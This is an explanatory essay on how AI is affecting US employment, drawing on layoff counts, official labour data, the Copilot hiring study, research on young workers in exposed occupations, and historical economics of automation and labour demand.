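Sarah Dong and Joseph Briggs, economists at Goldman Sachs, produced the figure of 208,000. They counted only layoffs that a company announced and attributed to AI (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Goldman crunches the layoff math*).

Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps dismissed workers find new jobs, publishes a similar count every month. *AI job cuts near 21,000* (Human Resources Director, 2026) gives its November figures for AI, and *Challenger Report* (Blumenfeld, 2026) gives the totals for all reasons.

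| Period in 2026 | All announced job cuts | Cuts attributed to AI | AI's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | 97,006 | 38,579 | 40% |
| October | 43,994 | 1,265 | 3% |
| November | 75,321 | 20,992 | 28% |
| January to November | 692,510 | 142,393 | 21% |

From 2023 through October 2026, Challenger counted about 193,000 announced layoffs attributed to AI, close to Goldman's 208,000. The similar totals show that both counted carefully, but both relied on the reasons companies gave, so the totals don't show that AI was the true cause.

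Monthly counts of job cuts attributed to AI vary widely because they depend on which large companies announce cuts, so the 97 percent fall between May and October does not reflect a decline in AI's ability to replace workers. In November, the household goods maker Procter & Gamble said it would reduce its product-supply workforce by 20 to 30 percent by 2030, and named AI among the reasons. Consumer products companies announced 16,807 cuts that month, and employers in Ohio, where Procter & Gamble is based, announced 15,790. Procter & Gamble's plan therefore probably explains much of the November rise.

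Job cuts announced all at once can also happen gradually. If a company announces 15,000 job cuts spread evenly until the end of 2030, it will cut about 300 jobs a month, and many of them could go through retirements and resignations. Challenger would count all 15,000 in the month of the announcement.

Job cuts attributed to AI were about 88,000 (160 percent) higher in the first 11 months of 2026 than in the same months of 2025, while cuts for all other reasons were 566,000 lower.

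### Why these counts can be too high or too low

Companies may blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway. Investors will probably be happier to hear that AI has made a firm more efficient than that it hired too many people. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen called AI a convenient scapegoat for downsizing, and said that until December 2025 it was not good enough to do the jobs that firms were cutting. *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) quotes his remark alongside warnings from other business leaders that AI would hurt new graduates.

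AI can also be the real reason for a layoff even if it does none of the work. Lichtenberg reports that Andy Challenger, an executive at the outplacement firm, said in April that the money for these jobs was going to AI whether or not AI was doing the work. A software company might close a marketing team to pay for computing equipment. That cut would belong in the count even though nothing had automated the team's work. Companies also announce some cuts that they never make.

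Counts of announced layoffs have the same gaps as the federal layoff survey that ended in 2013. They leave out firms that shrink through attrition or by hiring less, and they cannot show whether a competitor's use of AI led to a layoff. Small employers also rarely announce layoffs.

Employers also seem to have become more willing to name technology as a reason for layoffs. In the federal survey, they attributed only about one in a thousand job losses in large layoffs to automation, whereas in 2026 they named AI in about a fifth of announced cuts. The two sources are too different for an exact comparison, but the gap seems too large to be explained by any real increase alone.

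If the pace of January to November held for a full year, companies would attribute about 155,000 job cuts to AI, or 0.1 percent of payroll jobs. Bessen and colleagues estimated that automation displaced about 0.77 percent of Dutch workers a year. Most of them left a few at a time and would not have appeared in a count of announced layoffs, so even an accurate list of AI layoffs could miss most of the displacement.

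### Official figures on layoffs, hiring and unemployment

Government surveys count layoffs whether or not anyone announces them. In September 2026, US employers laid off or discharged 1.6 million people, or 1 percent of everyone on their payrolls, and the hiring rate was 3.4 percent. *White-collar opportunities drive job openings* (Irwin, 2026) reports that both rates were unchanged in October and that the layoff rate was near its historic low. New claims for unemployment benefits averaged 195,000 a week in early November, which Lichtenberg calls the slowest four-week pace on record.

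The job cuts that companies blamed on AI reached a record in May, equal to about 2.4 percent of a typical month's layoffs. In October the share was less than 0.1 percent. AI layoffs would have to be many times larger to be noticeable in the national figures.

The unemployment rate was 4.0 percent in November, far below the 10 to 20 percent that Amodei thought AI might cause by 2030. But the labour market was weaker than that rate suggests. Rainey (2026) reports in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* that employers cut 6,000 jobs, while analysts had expected a gain of about 90,000. Unemployment fell anyway because the labour force shrank by 178,000 in a month, and by a million over the year. Carl Weinberg, an economist at High Frequency Economics, saw the same figures as proof of a strong economy with few people left to hire.

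A low hiring rate can mean that employers want fewer workers or that fewer people are looking for work. Pay data give some support to the first explanation. Hourly wages rose by 3 percent over the year and prices by 3.7 percent, so employers were not bidding hard for scarce workers.

AI's effect is hard to detect in national job totals. In June, Goldman Sachs estimated from a model that AI was reducing employment in the industries it affected by a net 11,000 jobs a month. That is 0.2 percent of monthly hires, and revisions to the official figures often exceed 11,000 jobs. The revisions published with the November report removed 78,000 jobs from September and October.

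Goldman's economists see the job losses mainly in marketing, graphic design, customer service and some technology jobs. Outside manufacturing, industries that use more AI have also had weaker job growth and higher unemployment. This relationship is statistically significant, but the heaviest users are computing and publishing firms, which had other reasons to cut back after the pandemic. About a quarter of US workplaces used AI by late 2026.

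AI has also created jobs. Goldman estimates that construction employment linked to data centres, which house computers for AI, has risen 319,000 above its trend since 2022. Lichtenberg warns against subtracting one number from the other, because the 208,000 includes only announced layoffs and the construction jobs end when the data centres are finished.

The latest vacancy figures do not point to a collapse in white-collar work. Employers had 214,000 more openings in October than in September, and Irwin notes that openings rose by 162,000 in finance and insurance and by 108,000 in professional and business services. Both sectors employ many people whose work AI might do. One month of data is weak evidence, though, and the hiring rate did not rise with vacancies.

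### Fewer junior programmers hired, but no more departures

The best evidence on what happens inside firms comes from Raymond and Dillon. Their November 2026 paper studies GitHub Copilot, an AI assistant that could suggest lines of code as a programmer typed and answer questions in a chat window. The paper covers 5,414 multinational firms with 45 million workers, including 38 percent of all programmers in the United States.

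Firms that bought Copilot early had already been hiring faster than others, so a simple comparison would have made its effect on hiring look more positive than it was. To avoid this, Raymond and Dillon used the dates of contract reviews. All the firms were already customers of GitHub, a Microsoft platform where companies store and check their code, and they reviewed their contracts on schedules set before Copilot existed. A large firm usually needs its lawyers, security staff and purchasing department to approve new software, and a contract review already brings those people together. A firm with an early review was therefore more likely to buy Copilot early, for a reason unrelated to how many programmers it wanted.

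A year after its review, a firm was 20 percentage points more likely to have Copilot than a firm still waiting for one. Its monthly hiring of technical workers was 7.6 percent lower. This average understates the effect of Copilot, because most firms would have made the same decision about buying it whenever their review took place. Suppose 100 firms have a review and it prompts 20 of them to buy Copilot. If hiring falls by 6 percent on average across all 100, and the other 80 have not changed their hiring, it must have fallen by

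6 ÷ 0.20 = 30 percent

at the 20 firms.

Raymond and Dillon estimate that technical hiring fell 29 percent, from about 55 hires a quarter to 39, at firms that adopted Copilot because of a contract review. (Dividing 7.6 by 0.20 would give 38 percent, so the size of the fall depends on the method of calculation.) The estimate assumes that contract reviews affect hiring only through Copilot. Two findings support this assumption. Reviews made no difference to technical hiring before Copilot went on sale, or to the hiring of accountants and other non-technical professionals afterwards.

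Separations did not rise meaningfully. The total number of technical staff did not change measurably either, because 16 fewer hires a quarter is only about 0.2 percent of an average firm's 8,000 employees. If hiring stayed that low for five years and nothing else changed, the firm would make 320 fewer hires, equal to 4 percent of its workforce, without displacing anyone.

Almost all of the drop in hiring was in junior jobs that consist mostly of writing code. Firms prompted to adopt Copilot hired about 40 percent fewer junior software engineers, but no fewer experienced ones. Before Copilot, 72 percent of junior technical recruits started in coding-heavy jobs, and Raymond and Dillon estimate that adoption lowered this to 52 percent. The firms seem to have needed fewer people for the work that beginners do, even though generative AI had sped up beginners the most in earlier experiments.

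Firms set a higher standard for experienced recruits. The software engineers they hired after a review had about 1.3 more years of potential experience and were more likely to hold a master's degree or doctorate. Raymond and Dillon found no sign that firms were moving the work to India, where hiring seems to have slowed slightly more than at home.

This is closer to the effect of robots in Germany, where young people found fewer openings, than to the Dutch pattern of extra departures among long-serving staff. The study does not rule out that generative AI will displace existing workers. It follows firms for about a year after their reviews, and its data end in June 2025, before coding tools that can carry out long tasks unaided became common. It also covers only one occupation, programming, and large firms with high normal turnover can cut hiring more easily than small ones. Junior programmers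 whom these firms did not hire may have found jobs elsewhere.

Microsoft owns GitHub, Dillon works at Microsoft Research, and Raymond has received a fellowship from it. Microsoft has an obvious interest in the finding that its product does not lead to layoffs, but not in the finding about junior hiring.

Baird and colleagues (2026) found the opposite for recruitment. Firms that adopted Copilot hired more entry-level software engineers. Faster growth among early adopters could explain this, so the comparison based on review dates is more convincing.

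### Young workers in exposed occupations

Outside programming, researchers mostly look at whether employment has fallen more in jobs exposed to AI than in others. A common measure of exposure is based on the share of an occupation's tasks that a model such as OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) could help people do in half the time or less.

The best-known study, by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, uses payroll records. In their August 2026 revision, they put the employment shortfall at 19 percent for people aged 22 to 25 in the two-fifths of occupations most exposed to AI, according to *How Much Labour Displacement Do the Null Results on Generative AI Rule Out?* (Meng and Chen, 2026). Employment of older workers in exposed occupations continued to grow. Adjusting for education reduces the shortfall, and part of it predates generative AI.

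In a 2026 study, Tucker used government records on industries in each state and found that employment among 22-to-24-year-olds in industries exposed to AI had fallen 12.4 percent by the middle of 2025. Hiring of young workers had also slowed. Tucker attributes up to a quarter of the decline in employment to higher interest rates, which would leave a decline of at least 9.3 percent due to other causes, including AI.

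If firms' own use of AI caused these losses, they should be largest at the firms that use it most. Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger (2025) found slower hiring of junior workers at American firms that adopted AI. But in Denmark, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found that the decline in employment among young workers in exposed jobs was not concentrated in workplaces that encouraged staff to use AI.

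The Danish result is a serious problem for the simplest explanation, that an employer buys AI and then needs fewer beginners. AI could still have indirect effects, since employers without it might hire less because they expect to use it soon or because they lose business to firms that already have it. But something else that affected all employers, such as a weaker economy, could more easily produce the same pattern.

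New graduates should be among the first to suffer if firms hire fewer beginners. Fairlie and Wu used the government's monthly household survey to study people aged 22 to 25 with a bachelor's degree who had left education. They focused on June, July and August, when unemployment in this group is normally almost two percentage points higher than in the rest of the year. In summer 2026, graduate unemployment did not jump compared with earlier summers, and it did not rise significantly relative to the rates for older graduates or young people without degrees.

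Counting graduates who wanted a job but had not been looking for one added nearly two percentage points to the unemployment rate but did not reveal a significant increase. Graduates whose occupations allowed remote work did show some sign of higher unemployment in 2026.

Fairlie and Wu's findings are compatible with the payroll evidence. A graduate who hoped to become a programmer and now works in a shop counts as employed, so exposed occupations could lose young workers without a rise in unemployment. Something similar happened when American cities replaced their telephone operators. The survey also includes few recent graduates in any one month, so a modest rise in their unemployment might not have been statistically significant.

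### Hires, separations and two earlier recessions

Meng and Chen (2026), in *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence*, asked whether young workers' losses came from fewer hires or more departures, and whether the pattern was new. In 21 states with long records, they compared average employment from late 2021 through the third quarter of 2022 with employment at the end of 2025.

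| Group | Change in employment |
|---|---|
| Ages 22 to 24, most exposed industries | −13% |
| Ages 22 to 24, other industries | +9% |
| Ages 35 to 44, most exposed industries | +2% |
| Ages 35 to 44, other industries | +7% |

(The percentages convert Meng and Chen's logarithmic figures, and the last row follows from the other three and their published total.) Young people's employment in exposed industries fell relative to other industries, but so did older people's, by less. The calculation compares the two relative changes:

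(0.87 ÷ 1.09) ÷ (1.02 ÷ 1.07) ≈ 0.84

Young workers in exposed industries therefore lost about 16 percent beyond what one would expect from older workers and other industries.

The household survey gives a relative loss of about 12 percent for young people in exposed occupations, although their number had barely changed. When each combination of state and occupation counts equally, the loss shrinks to 2 percent and could be due to chance. The result from employers' records remains negative under a similar test.

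Meng and Chen then repeated the comparison for the recessions of 2001 and 2008–2009 and their aftermaths, sorting industries by the same measure of exposure to generative AI. Young workers' relative losses in the two periods were about 15 and 18 percent, almost the same as now. Generative AI did not exist then, so the industries now exposed to it must already have been ones where young workers did badly in downturns.

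In the earlier periods, older workers in exposed industries lost jobs too, but recently their employment has held steady or grown slightly. The recent job loss among young workers is also larger than usual for a period without a recession. AI that replaces beginners' work could produce this pattern, but so could a long slump in hiring with few layoffs.

The split between hires and departures depends on how researchers count very short jobs. Suppose employers have 100 young workers at the start of a quarter and hire 30 more. Twelve of the recruits and 25 of the original 100 leave before the quarter ends, so 93 remain. Counting everyone gives 30 hires and 37 departures. Counting only people employed at the start or end of the quarter gives 18 hires and 25 departures. If employers offered no very short jobs in another quarter but everything else stayed the same, 93 young workers would again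 remain, but hiring would be 40 percent lower on the first count and unchanged on the second.

Meng and Chen found that fewer lasting hires contributed to young workers' relative losses, but that employers had not cut hiring of young people by a larger proportion than hiring of older people. Young workers can still lose more from the same proportional cut because they start new jobs more often. If employers hire 40 young people a year for every 100 young staff, and 10 older people for every 100 older staff, cutting all hiring by a tenth means four fewer young hires and one fewer older hire. A general slowdown could therefore hurt young workers most even if employers treated every age group alike.

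They conclude that young people may have weaker access to exposed jobs, but that their data cannot show whether AI is the cause. They also cite French records of permanent contracts, which show fewer hires and fewer terminations among young workers in highly exposed jobs. That fits slower recruitment better than a wave of dismissals.

### Interest rates, pandemic hiring and 1.5 million missing jobs

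The largest estimate of missing hires comes from the Burning Glass Institute, a labour market research group, and RAISE US, a group co-founded by the former Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports that the United States had about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, about 1.5 million fewer than the 33.4 million it would have had if the growth of 2005 to 2019 had continued. It says the missing workers "aren't being laid off" but were never hired.

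The 1.5 million figure depends on the assumption that white-collar employment would otherwise have followed its old trend after 2019. If growth would have slowed by about two-thirds of a percentage point a year anyway, for example because the population is ageing, there would be no gap. According to the same report, white-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has gained 4.4 million jobs. This comparison does not depend on any trend.

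AI is unlikely to explain all of the gap. If the 11,000 jobs a month in Goldman's model had disappeared every month since May 2023, the total by October 2026 would be about 460,000, less than a third of 1.5 million. The researchers mention higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom as other possible causes.

These causes are hard to separate because they occurred close together. Technology companies hired heavily during the pandemic. The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, which made growth more expensive to finance, and OpenAI released ChatGPT that November. A chart showing white-collar hiring turning down in late 2022 could support any of the three explanations.

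Raymond and Dillon's data give a rough idea of how much technical hiring would have fallen without AI. Among firms that did not adopt Copilot during the study, the monthly hiring rate for technical workers fell by one-third, from 2.7 percent in January 2022 to 1.8 percent in December 2024. They estimate that general conditions in technical occupations account for at least half of the fall in technical hiring after 2022. Comparing programmers with nurses and attributing the whole difference to AI would therefore greatly overstate AI's effect.

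Interest rates are a weaker explanation for the gap between younger and older workers. In a February 2026 note, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no sign that exposed occupations were more sensitive to interest rates than others. Once they controlled for conditions at each firm, the decline among young workers became statistically detectable only in 2024, well after rates had started to rise. But their measure of sensitivity is indirect, and Meng and Chen could not rule out an interest-rate effect in their own data.

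Employers have also been changing the jobs they advertise. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (Wang, Wei and Wang, 2026) used AI to read a sample of 9.4 million US job advertisements from January 2021 to June 2025 and judge how many of the listed tasks generative AI could do or speed up. The average was lower from the third quarter of 2023 than before. About 52 percent of the decline came from employers advertising fewer of the kinds of jobs more exposed to AI, 39 percent from changes to the tasks within the same kinds of jobs, and the rest from a combination of the two.

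Employers might rewrite an advertisement for other reasons, so this does not prove that AI caused the change. But it shows a weakness in studies that give each occupation a fixed exposure score. A junior analyst hired in 2025 may do different work from one hired in 2021, and the firm may have kept the job because it changed the work.

### What the studies that found no effect can rule out

Most studies that compare occupations by exposure have found no clear fall in employment. They include work by the Budget Lab at Yale University and a separate paper by Chandar, one of the three researchers behind the payroll study. In the November 2026 version of their paper on these null results, Meng and Chen calculate how large a loss the studies could have missed.

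Meng and Chen start from surveys of working Americans aged 18 to 64. Between late 2024 and mid-2026, these workers used generative AI for 4.1 to 6.3 percent of their working hours and said it saved them 1.4 to 2.2 percent of their total working time. For the dates relevant to the Budget Lab comparison, they saved about 0.36 hours per hour of use. In the most pessimistic case, employers use none of the saved time to get more work done and cut employment by the full amount.

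An invented example shows why this would be hard to detect. Suppose people in exposed occupations use AI for 10 percent of their hours and everyone else for 2 percent, a difference of 8 percentage points. If all the saved time became lost employment, employment in the exposed occupations would fall behind by only

8 × 0.36 ≈ 2.9 percent.

A study that finds no difference, with a margin of error of 3.1 percent, cannot rule out a loss of up to 3.1 percent. For each hour of AI use, the largest loss it cannot rule out is 3.1 ÷ 8 ≈ 0.39.

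The real calculations use detailed occupations and official survey data, but the logic is much the same. Meng and Chen's main re-estimates give these results:

| Study re-estimated | Largest loss the data allow, per hour of AI use | Loss if all saved time became lost employment |
|---|---|---|
| Budget Lab | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| Budget Lab, after removing the 2015–2019 trend | 0.38 | 0.36 |
| Chandar | 0.45 | 0.35 |

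In every case, the data cannot rule out a loss slightly larger than the most pessimistic one. A separate comparison of 686 occupations from 2022 to 2025 was even less precise. Its standard error would have to fall by 51 to 64 percent to rule out that loss.

In a country with about 164 million employed people, 1.4 to 2.2 percent of working time is very roughly equivalent to 2 million to 3.5 million jobs. That is around ten times, or more, the number of job cuts companies have attributed to AI since 2023. A study could find "no effect" and still miss a loss of that size, especially if it came from reduced hiring rather than layoffs.

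The calculation does not show that such losses have occurred. Employers normally use some of the time they save to produce more, and the most likely effect in several of these studies is close to zero. Their results are also evidence against much larger losses in exposed occupations, at least up to 2026, because a loss well above 0.39 per hour of AI use would probably have been visible. They are weaker evidence about a loss spread evenly across all occupations, because comparing one occupation with another cannot detect it.

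The difference between 0.39 and 0.36 is too small to support a strong conclusion. It depends on assuming that people's use of AI rises in proportion to their occupation's exposure, and that each hour of use has the same effect on employment everywhere. Meng and Chen also chose some details of the method after seeing the results, as they acknowledge. Slightly different choices could have put the limit just below the pessimistic case instead of just above it. More precise employment figures would help, but only if surveys also recorded how many hours people in each occupation spend using AI.

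## Why displaced workers have not added up to mass unemployment

In 1900, agriculture employed 41 percent of American workers. By 2000 it employed only 2 percent, mostly because machines had taken over the work, yet unemployment that year was about 4 percent.

A machine that can do someone's work adds to unemployment only if firms buy it, it does enough of the job to make the worker unnecessary, and customers don't respond to lower prices by buying much more. The displaced worker then has to look for another job and fail to find one. In the past, the effect on unemployment has usually shrunk over these steps. That may not happen again, and some economists think AI could weaken most of these protections.

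### Firms adopt machines slowly

Whether a machine pays for itself depends on the wages it saves. An accountant and a file clerk may both add up columns of figures, but the accountant's time costs more, so a firm gains more by automating the accountant's sums. James Bessen uses this example in *How Computer Automation Affects Occupations* (2016) to explain which Americans work with computers. He reports that pay predicted computer use much better than how routine the work was.

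He also checked the judgements behind Frey and Osborne's 47 percent estimate. Their experts had decided that 2013 technology could fully automate 37 of 70 occupations, including accountant, bank loan officer and courier. By 2016, employers had not fully automated any of the 37. Three years is a short test, but accountants and loan officers were still working when Bessen and colleagues revisited the question in 2020.

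Customers can also delay automation. The automatic elevator existed by 1900, but Americans took another five decades to feel comfortable using one, according to Fox News' *Machines have only completely stolen one US occupation since 1950*.

The speed of adoption affects how many people are looking for work at once. Suppose a technology will eventually displace one worker in five, and each needs three months to find another job. If firms adopt it evenly over 40 years, it displaces 0.5 percent of the workforce a year and adds about 0.1 percentage points to unemployment. If they adopt it over five years, it displaces 4 percent a year and adds one percentage point, or more if competition among jobseekers makes their searches longer. Over 40 years, most of the original workforce would also retire, so firms could make many of the cuts by not replacing people who leave.

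Slow adoption only postpones job losses, and the delay would give workers little protection from a technology that most firms could start using within a few years. Firms can adopt generative AI more quickly than they could automatic elevators, because it runs on computers office workers already have, although large firms still have to approve it.

### Machines take over tasks more often than whole jobs

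Bessen traced the 271 occupations in the 1950 US census to 2010 and found only one, elevator operator, that had disappeared mainly because of automation. Fox News reports that 32 others, including boardinghouse keeper, disappeared because demand fell, and five, including telegraph operator, because their technology became obsolete.

Bessen's count of which occupations survived automation is good evidence only that machines rarely take over everything an occupation does. It treats an occupation as surviving even if nearly all its jobs have gone, as with telephone operators. Telegraph operators also lost their jobs to technology, although Bessen does not call that automation.

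When machines take over most of a job, the number of people doing it can still grow if sales of the product rise enough. In the nineteenth century, machines took over more than 98 percent of the labour needed to weave a yard of cloth. Each yard then needed about one-fiftieth as much labour, so the mills could keep all their weavers if they sold about 50 times as much cloth. The number of weaving jobs rose. If machines had taken over the remaining labour as well, there would have been no weaving jobs left, however much cloth the mills sold.

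Liu, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2025), in *Technology and Labor Markets*, tested how employment in an occupation depends on whether new technology affects many of its tasks or only a few. They had a language model describe the tasks of each US census occupation in every decade from 1850 to 2010, then measured how closely patents from the same period matched those descriptions. Employment tended to fall in occupations where new technology affected the tasks heavily on average. Among occupations with the same average effect, employment did better where the technology affected only a few tasks, because workers could spend the time they saved on the rest.

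They compare the automatic telephone exchange, which took over nearly everything an operator did, with software that files an academic economist's expenses. The pattern did not hold between 1880 and 1920, when the definitions of occupations changed. A language model's account of what a clerk did in 1860 may also be wrong in places, so the later results are more reliable.

Partial automation can still eliminate jobs by moving work from one occupation to another. Until the 1980s, a graphic designer drew a page and sent it to a typesetter, who set it and sent it back for corrections. Desktop publishing software let designers produce the finished page themselves, and the number of design jobs grew while typesetting jobs declined.

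Bessen found the same pattern across US occupations between 1980 and 2013. At the average level of computer use, an occupation's own use was associated with about 1.7 percent more job growth a year, but computer use by other workers in the same industry was associated with slower growth. Combined, the two were associated with a net gain of 0.45 percent a year. These associations don't show that computers caused the growth, because computers may have spread faster in occupations that were already growing.

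Workers lose this protection when one technology covers nearly all of an occupation's tasks, or when the tasks that remain need very few people.

### Cheaper output can create more work

When a product takes less labour to make, its price usually falls and people buy more of it. The effect on jobs depends on the price elasticity of demand, the percentage by which the quantity bought rises when the price falls by 1 percent. *AI and Jobs* (Bessen, 2018) derives this relationship from a simple model.

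Let A be output per worker, L the number of workers and w the wage. The industry produces A × L. If firms compete and labour is their only cost, the price is

p = w ÷ A,

so a 1 percent rise in productivity lowers the price by about 1 percent. If customers buy the quantity D(p) at that price, the industry needs

L = D(p) ÷ A

workers. Write ε for the elasticity. When A rises by 1 percent, D(p) rises by ε percent, so L changes by ε − 1 percent. For small changes, then,

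growth in employment = (ε − 1) × growth in productivity.

An elasticity above 1 means that automation adds jobs in the industry, and an elasticity below 1 means that it removes them. Larger changes compound. If productivity doubles and the elasticity stays constant, employment is multiplied by 2 to the power of ε − 1:

| Elasticity | Price | Quantity sold | Jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | Halves | 2.83 times as much | 41% more |
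| 1 | Halves | Twice as much | No change |
| 0.5 | Halves | 1.41 times as much | 29% fewer |

Demand for US cotton cloth was of both kinds at different times. During the nineteenth century, output per worker rose nearly 30-fold and consumption of cotton cloth rose 100-fold. If imports and working hours had not changed, the industry would have needed more than three times as many workers. It gained jobs for over a century and had about 400,000 workers in 1940. By 2020 it had fewer than 20,000, although productivity had kept rising at about the same rate. Imports explain some of the later losses, but Bessen and colleagues attribute most of the fall to automation.

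People in the early 1800s owned few clothes and bought more as soon as they could afford them. By the middle of the twentieth century they had full wardrobes, as well as curtains and upholstery, and cheaper cloth no longer tempted them much. Bessen estimates that demand changed in the same way in two other industries:

| Industry | Early elasticity | Late elasticity |
|---|---|---|
| Cotton cloth | 2.13 (1810) | 0.02 (1995) |
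| Steel | 3.49 (1860) | 0.16 (1982) |
| Motor vehicles | 6.77 (1910) | 0.15 (2007) |

His explanation is that people value some uses of a product more than others. In an imaginary village, people could use 100 yards of cloth, and the value of those uses is spread evenly from nothing to 10 dollars a yard. They buy cloth for every use worth more than the price. Wages are a dollar an hour and labour is the only cost, so a yard that takes eight hours to make costs 8 dollars.

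| Hours of work per yard | Price per yard | Yards bought | Total hours of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | $8 | 20 | 160 |
| 5 | $5 | 50 | 250 |
| 2 | $2 | 80 | 160 |
| 1 | $1 | 90 | 90 |

Productivity rises at every step, but the amount of work first grows and then shrinks.

Bessen's model closely fits the history of all three industries. This is weaker support than it seems, because prices and consumption each moved in one direction for decades, and many models would fit such trends. But the model also explains why automation can add jobs to an industry in one century and remove them in the next, which the claim that machines destroy jobs does not explain.

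Lower production costs will not save jobs if people already have as much of the product as they want, or if a firm with no competitors keeps its price up and takes the savings as profit. Even demand that responds strongly to lower prices cannot help workers whom machines have replaced completely. AI's effect on jobs will differ between industries, because customers may want far more software if it becomes cheaper but not many more tax returns.

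### Jobs appear in other industries

An industry can lose jobs while the economy as a whole gains them. If cheaper cloth lowers costs for clothing makers, they may expand. Shoppers who spend less on clothes can also spend more on restaurant meals.

In *Is Automation Labor Share–Displacing?*, Autor and Salomons (2018) measured these effects in 28 industries across 19 developed countries from 1970 to 2007. They used growth in total factor productivity, the part of output growth that does not come from using more labour or capital. To avoid confusing cause and effect, they predicted each industry's productivity growth from that of the same industry in other countries.

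| Where productivity growth changed employment | Approximate change per year |
|---|---|
| In the industry that became more productive | −0.22% |
| In industries that buy from it | +0.35% |
| In industries that sell to it | +0.05% |
| Across the economy, through higher income | +0.30% |
| Total | +0.48% |

Over 37 years, the industries' own productivity growth lowered employment by about 8 percent, but the total effect was a gain of nearly 20 percent.

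The income effect is the least certain part of the estimate. It relies on employment in each industry rising when the rest of the national economy grows, but both could rise for other reasons, such as population growth. Without the income effect, the total would still be a gain of about 0.18 percent a year. A bigger limitation is that total factor productivity includes every kind of improvement, from robots to better management, so the study cannot isolate the effect of automation.

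Employment gains elsewhere made up for the jobs lost, but nothing offset the fall in workers' share of income. Autor and Salomons estimate that productivity growth lowered labour's share of value added by about 10 percent over the period, from roughly 67 to 61 percent.

These gains depend on some industries still needing workers while others cut jobs. They would be much smaller if most industries automated at once, or if the extra income went to people who spent it on things that take little labour to produce. They can also come too late or in the wrong place for the person who lost a job. A redundant textile worker may not be able to move to the city where restaurants are hiring.

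### New kinds of work

Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo describe automation and new work as opposing forces. Automation takes tasks away from people, while new tasks give them other work. Automation alone would leave people with an ever narrower range of jobs, but the range has widened.

The Census Bureau keeps an index of about 30,000 job titles and adds new ones when enough people report them. "Technician, fingernail" entered the index in 2000 and "solar photovoltaic electrician" in 2018. In *New Frontiers*, Autor, Chin and colleagues (2024) used eight decades of these additions to estimate that most American workers are now in specialties introduced since 1940.

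They also used patents to study which inventions lead to new work. Inventions that improve what an occupation produces, such as a method of strengthening fingernails, tend to create new job titles and raise employment. Employment falls, and no new titles appear, when an invention does what workers already do, as a machine that processes mail does. Many occupations face both kinds of invention. They found the same pattern using breakthroughs from two decades earlier, which are unlikely to reflect current demand for workers.

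Over the past four decades, the harm from automating inventions seems to have grown, while the benefit from the other kind has not. Autor and colleagues warn that their measures are too rough to establish this.

*What makes new work different from more work?*, a summary from the MIT Stone Center, gives a smaller figure for new work, reporting that 18 percent of US workers in 2011–2023 had jobs introduced since 1970. Some of the gap is due to the later starting date, but the methods also differ. The 2024 study assumed that new job titles in an occupation had as many workers on average as old ones, whereas the newer research counted what people wrote on their census forms. The newer method is more reliable, so it is safer to say that new work is a large part of employment than that it is the majority.

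Displaced workers often do not get jobs in new kinds of work. *What Makes New Work Different from More Work?* (Autor, Chin and colleagues, 2026) found that people in new work are younger and better educated than other workers, even within the same occupation and industry. They also earn more, because few people have the necessary expertise at first, but this pay advantage fades as others learn it. Since 1980, new work has appeared mainly in highly paid professions and, to a lesser extent, in low-paid services, so a 55-year-old clerk who loses her job may find little new work at middling pay.

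New tasks can prevent mass unemployment only if they appear quickly enough and people can do them better or more cheaply than machines.

### Losses that do not count as unemployment

Some displaced workers don't count as unemployed because they retire early, as a few did in the Netherlands, or stop looking for work for other reasons. Others don't count because they take another job, though with fewer hours or lower pay.

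Shorter hours can spread a large fall in labour over a whole workforce. The American full-time week shrank so much between 1830 and 1970 that about 57 people working the 1830 week would have put in as many hours as 100 people working the 1970 week. Much of that reduction was welcome, because people with higher incomes wanted more free time, but it also meant that the same amount of work employed more people.

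Lower pay can save jobs too, because it gives employers less reason to replace people. *Organizing Intelligence* (2026) explores this in an economic model with 14 human workers. In one version, AI firms enter the market, output rises, prices fall, and all 14 people keep their jobs at lower wages. The model illustrates how AI could do serious harm without raising unemployment, though a model this small is not evidence about the real economy.

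Each of these adjustments has a limit. People who need the income cannot retire or cut their hours. Wages cannot fall below a legal minimum or what someone needs to live on, and once they reach that level, employers will cut jobs instead.

### The case that AI is different

Economists have long answered fears that machines will take jobs by pointing to the lump of labour fallacy, the mistaken belief that there is a fixed amount of work to do. The British economist David Schloss coined the phrase in 1891. Economists usually argue that people always want more, so higher productivity increases demand for labour.

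Autor and colleagues point out in their 2026 paper that even if people want more without limit, machines could supply it. Demand for labour keeps up with productivity only if labour's share of income stays constant, and in the United States that share has fallen by about 10 percent since the early 2000s. They discuss a possibility that the economist Daniel Susskind calls task encroachment, in which machines take over more and more tasks until labour's share approaches zero.

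In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) works out what could happen if computers were able to do all economically valuable work. He concludes that, in the long run, machines would do all the work that growth depends on, while people might keep some of the rest. Wages would settle at the value of the computing power needed to do the same work, and labour's share of national income would approach zero. In their published *Discussion*, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) call these predictions striking and note that they describe a world with abundant computing.

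Labour's share of national income can fall close to zero without causing unemployment or even lower wages. If total wages stayed at 60 while national income grew from 100 to 1,000, labour's share would fall from 60 percent to 6 percent without anyone losing a job or taking a pay cut. The danger is that computing becomes so cheap that wages fall too far.

Suppose the computing needed to do an hour of someone's work costs 20 dollars. An employer who could use either would hire the person at any wage below 20 dollars. If that cost falls to 5 dollars, the person has to accept less than 5 to keep the job. A minimum wage of 10 dollars would make such a wage illegal, and without one the worker might be better off living on benefits or savings. *Organizing Intelligence* similarly concludes that people can keep their jobs even when AI is better at all of them, as long as their wages reflect the cost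 of computing and still exceed what they could get by not working.

#### Speed

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of dangers from AI, argues that AI might displace people faster than new industries can employ them. Atkinson quotes a Secretary of Labor who made the same argument about earlier technology in 1927.

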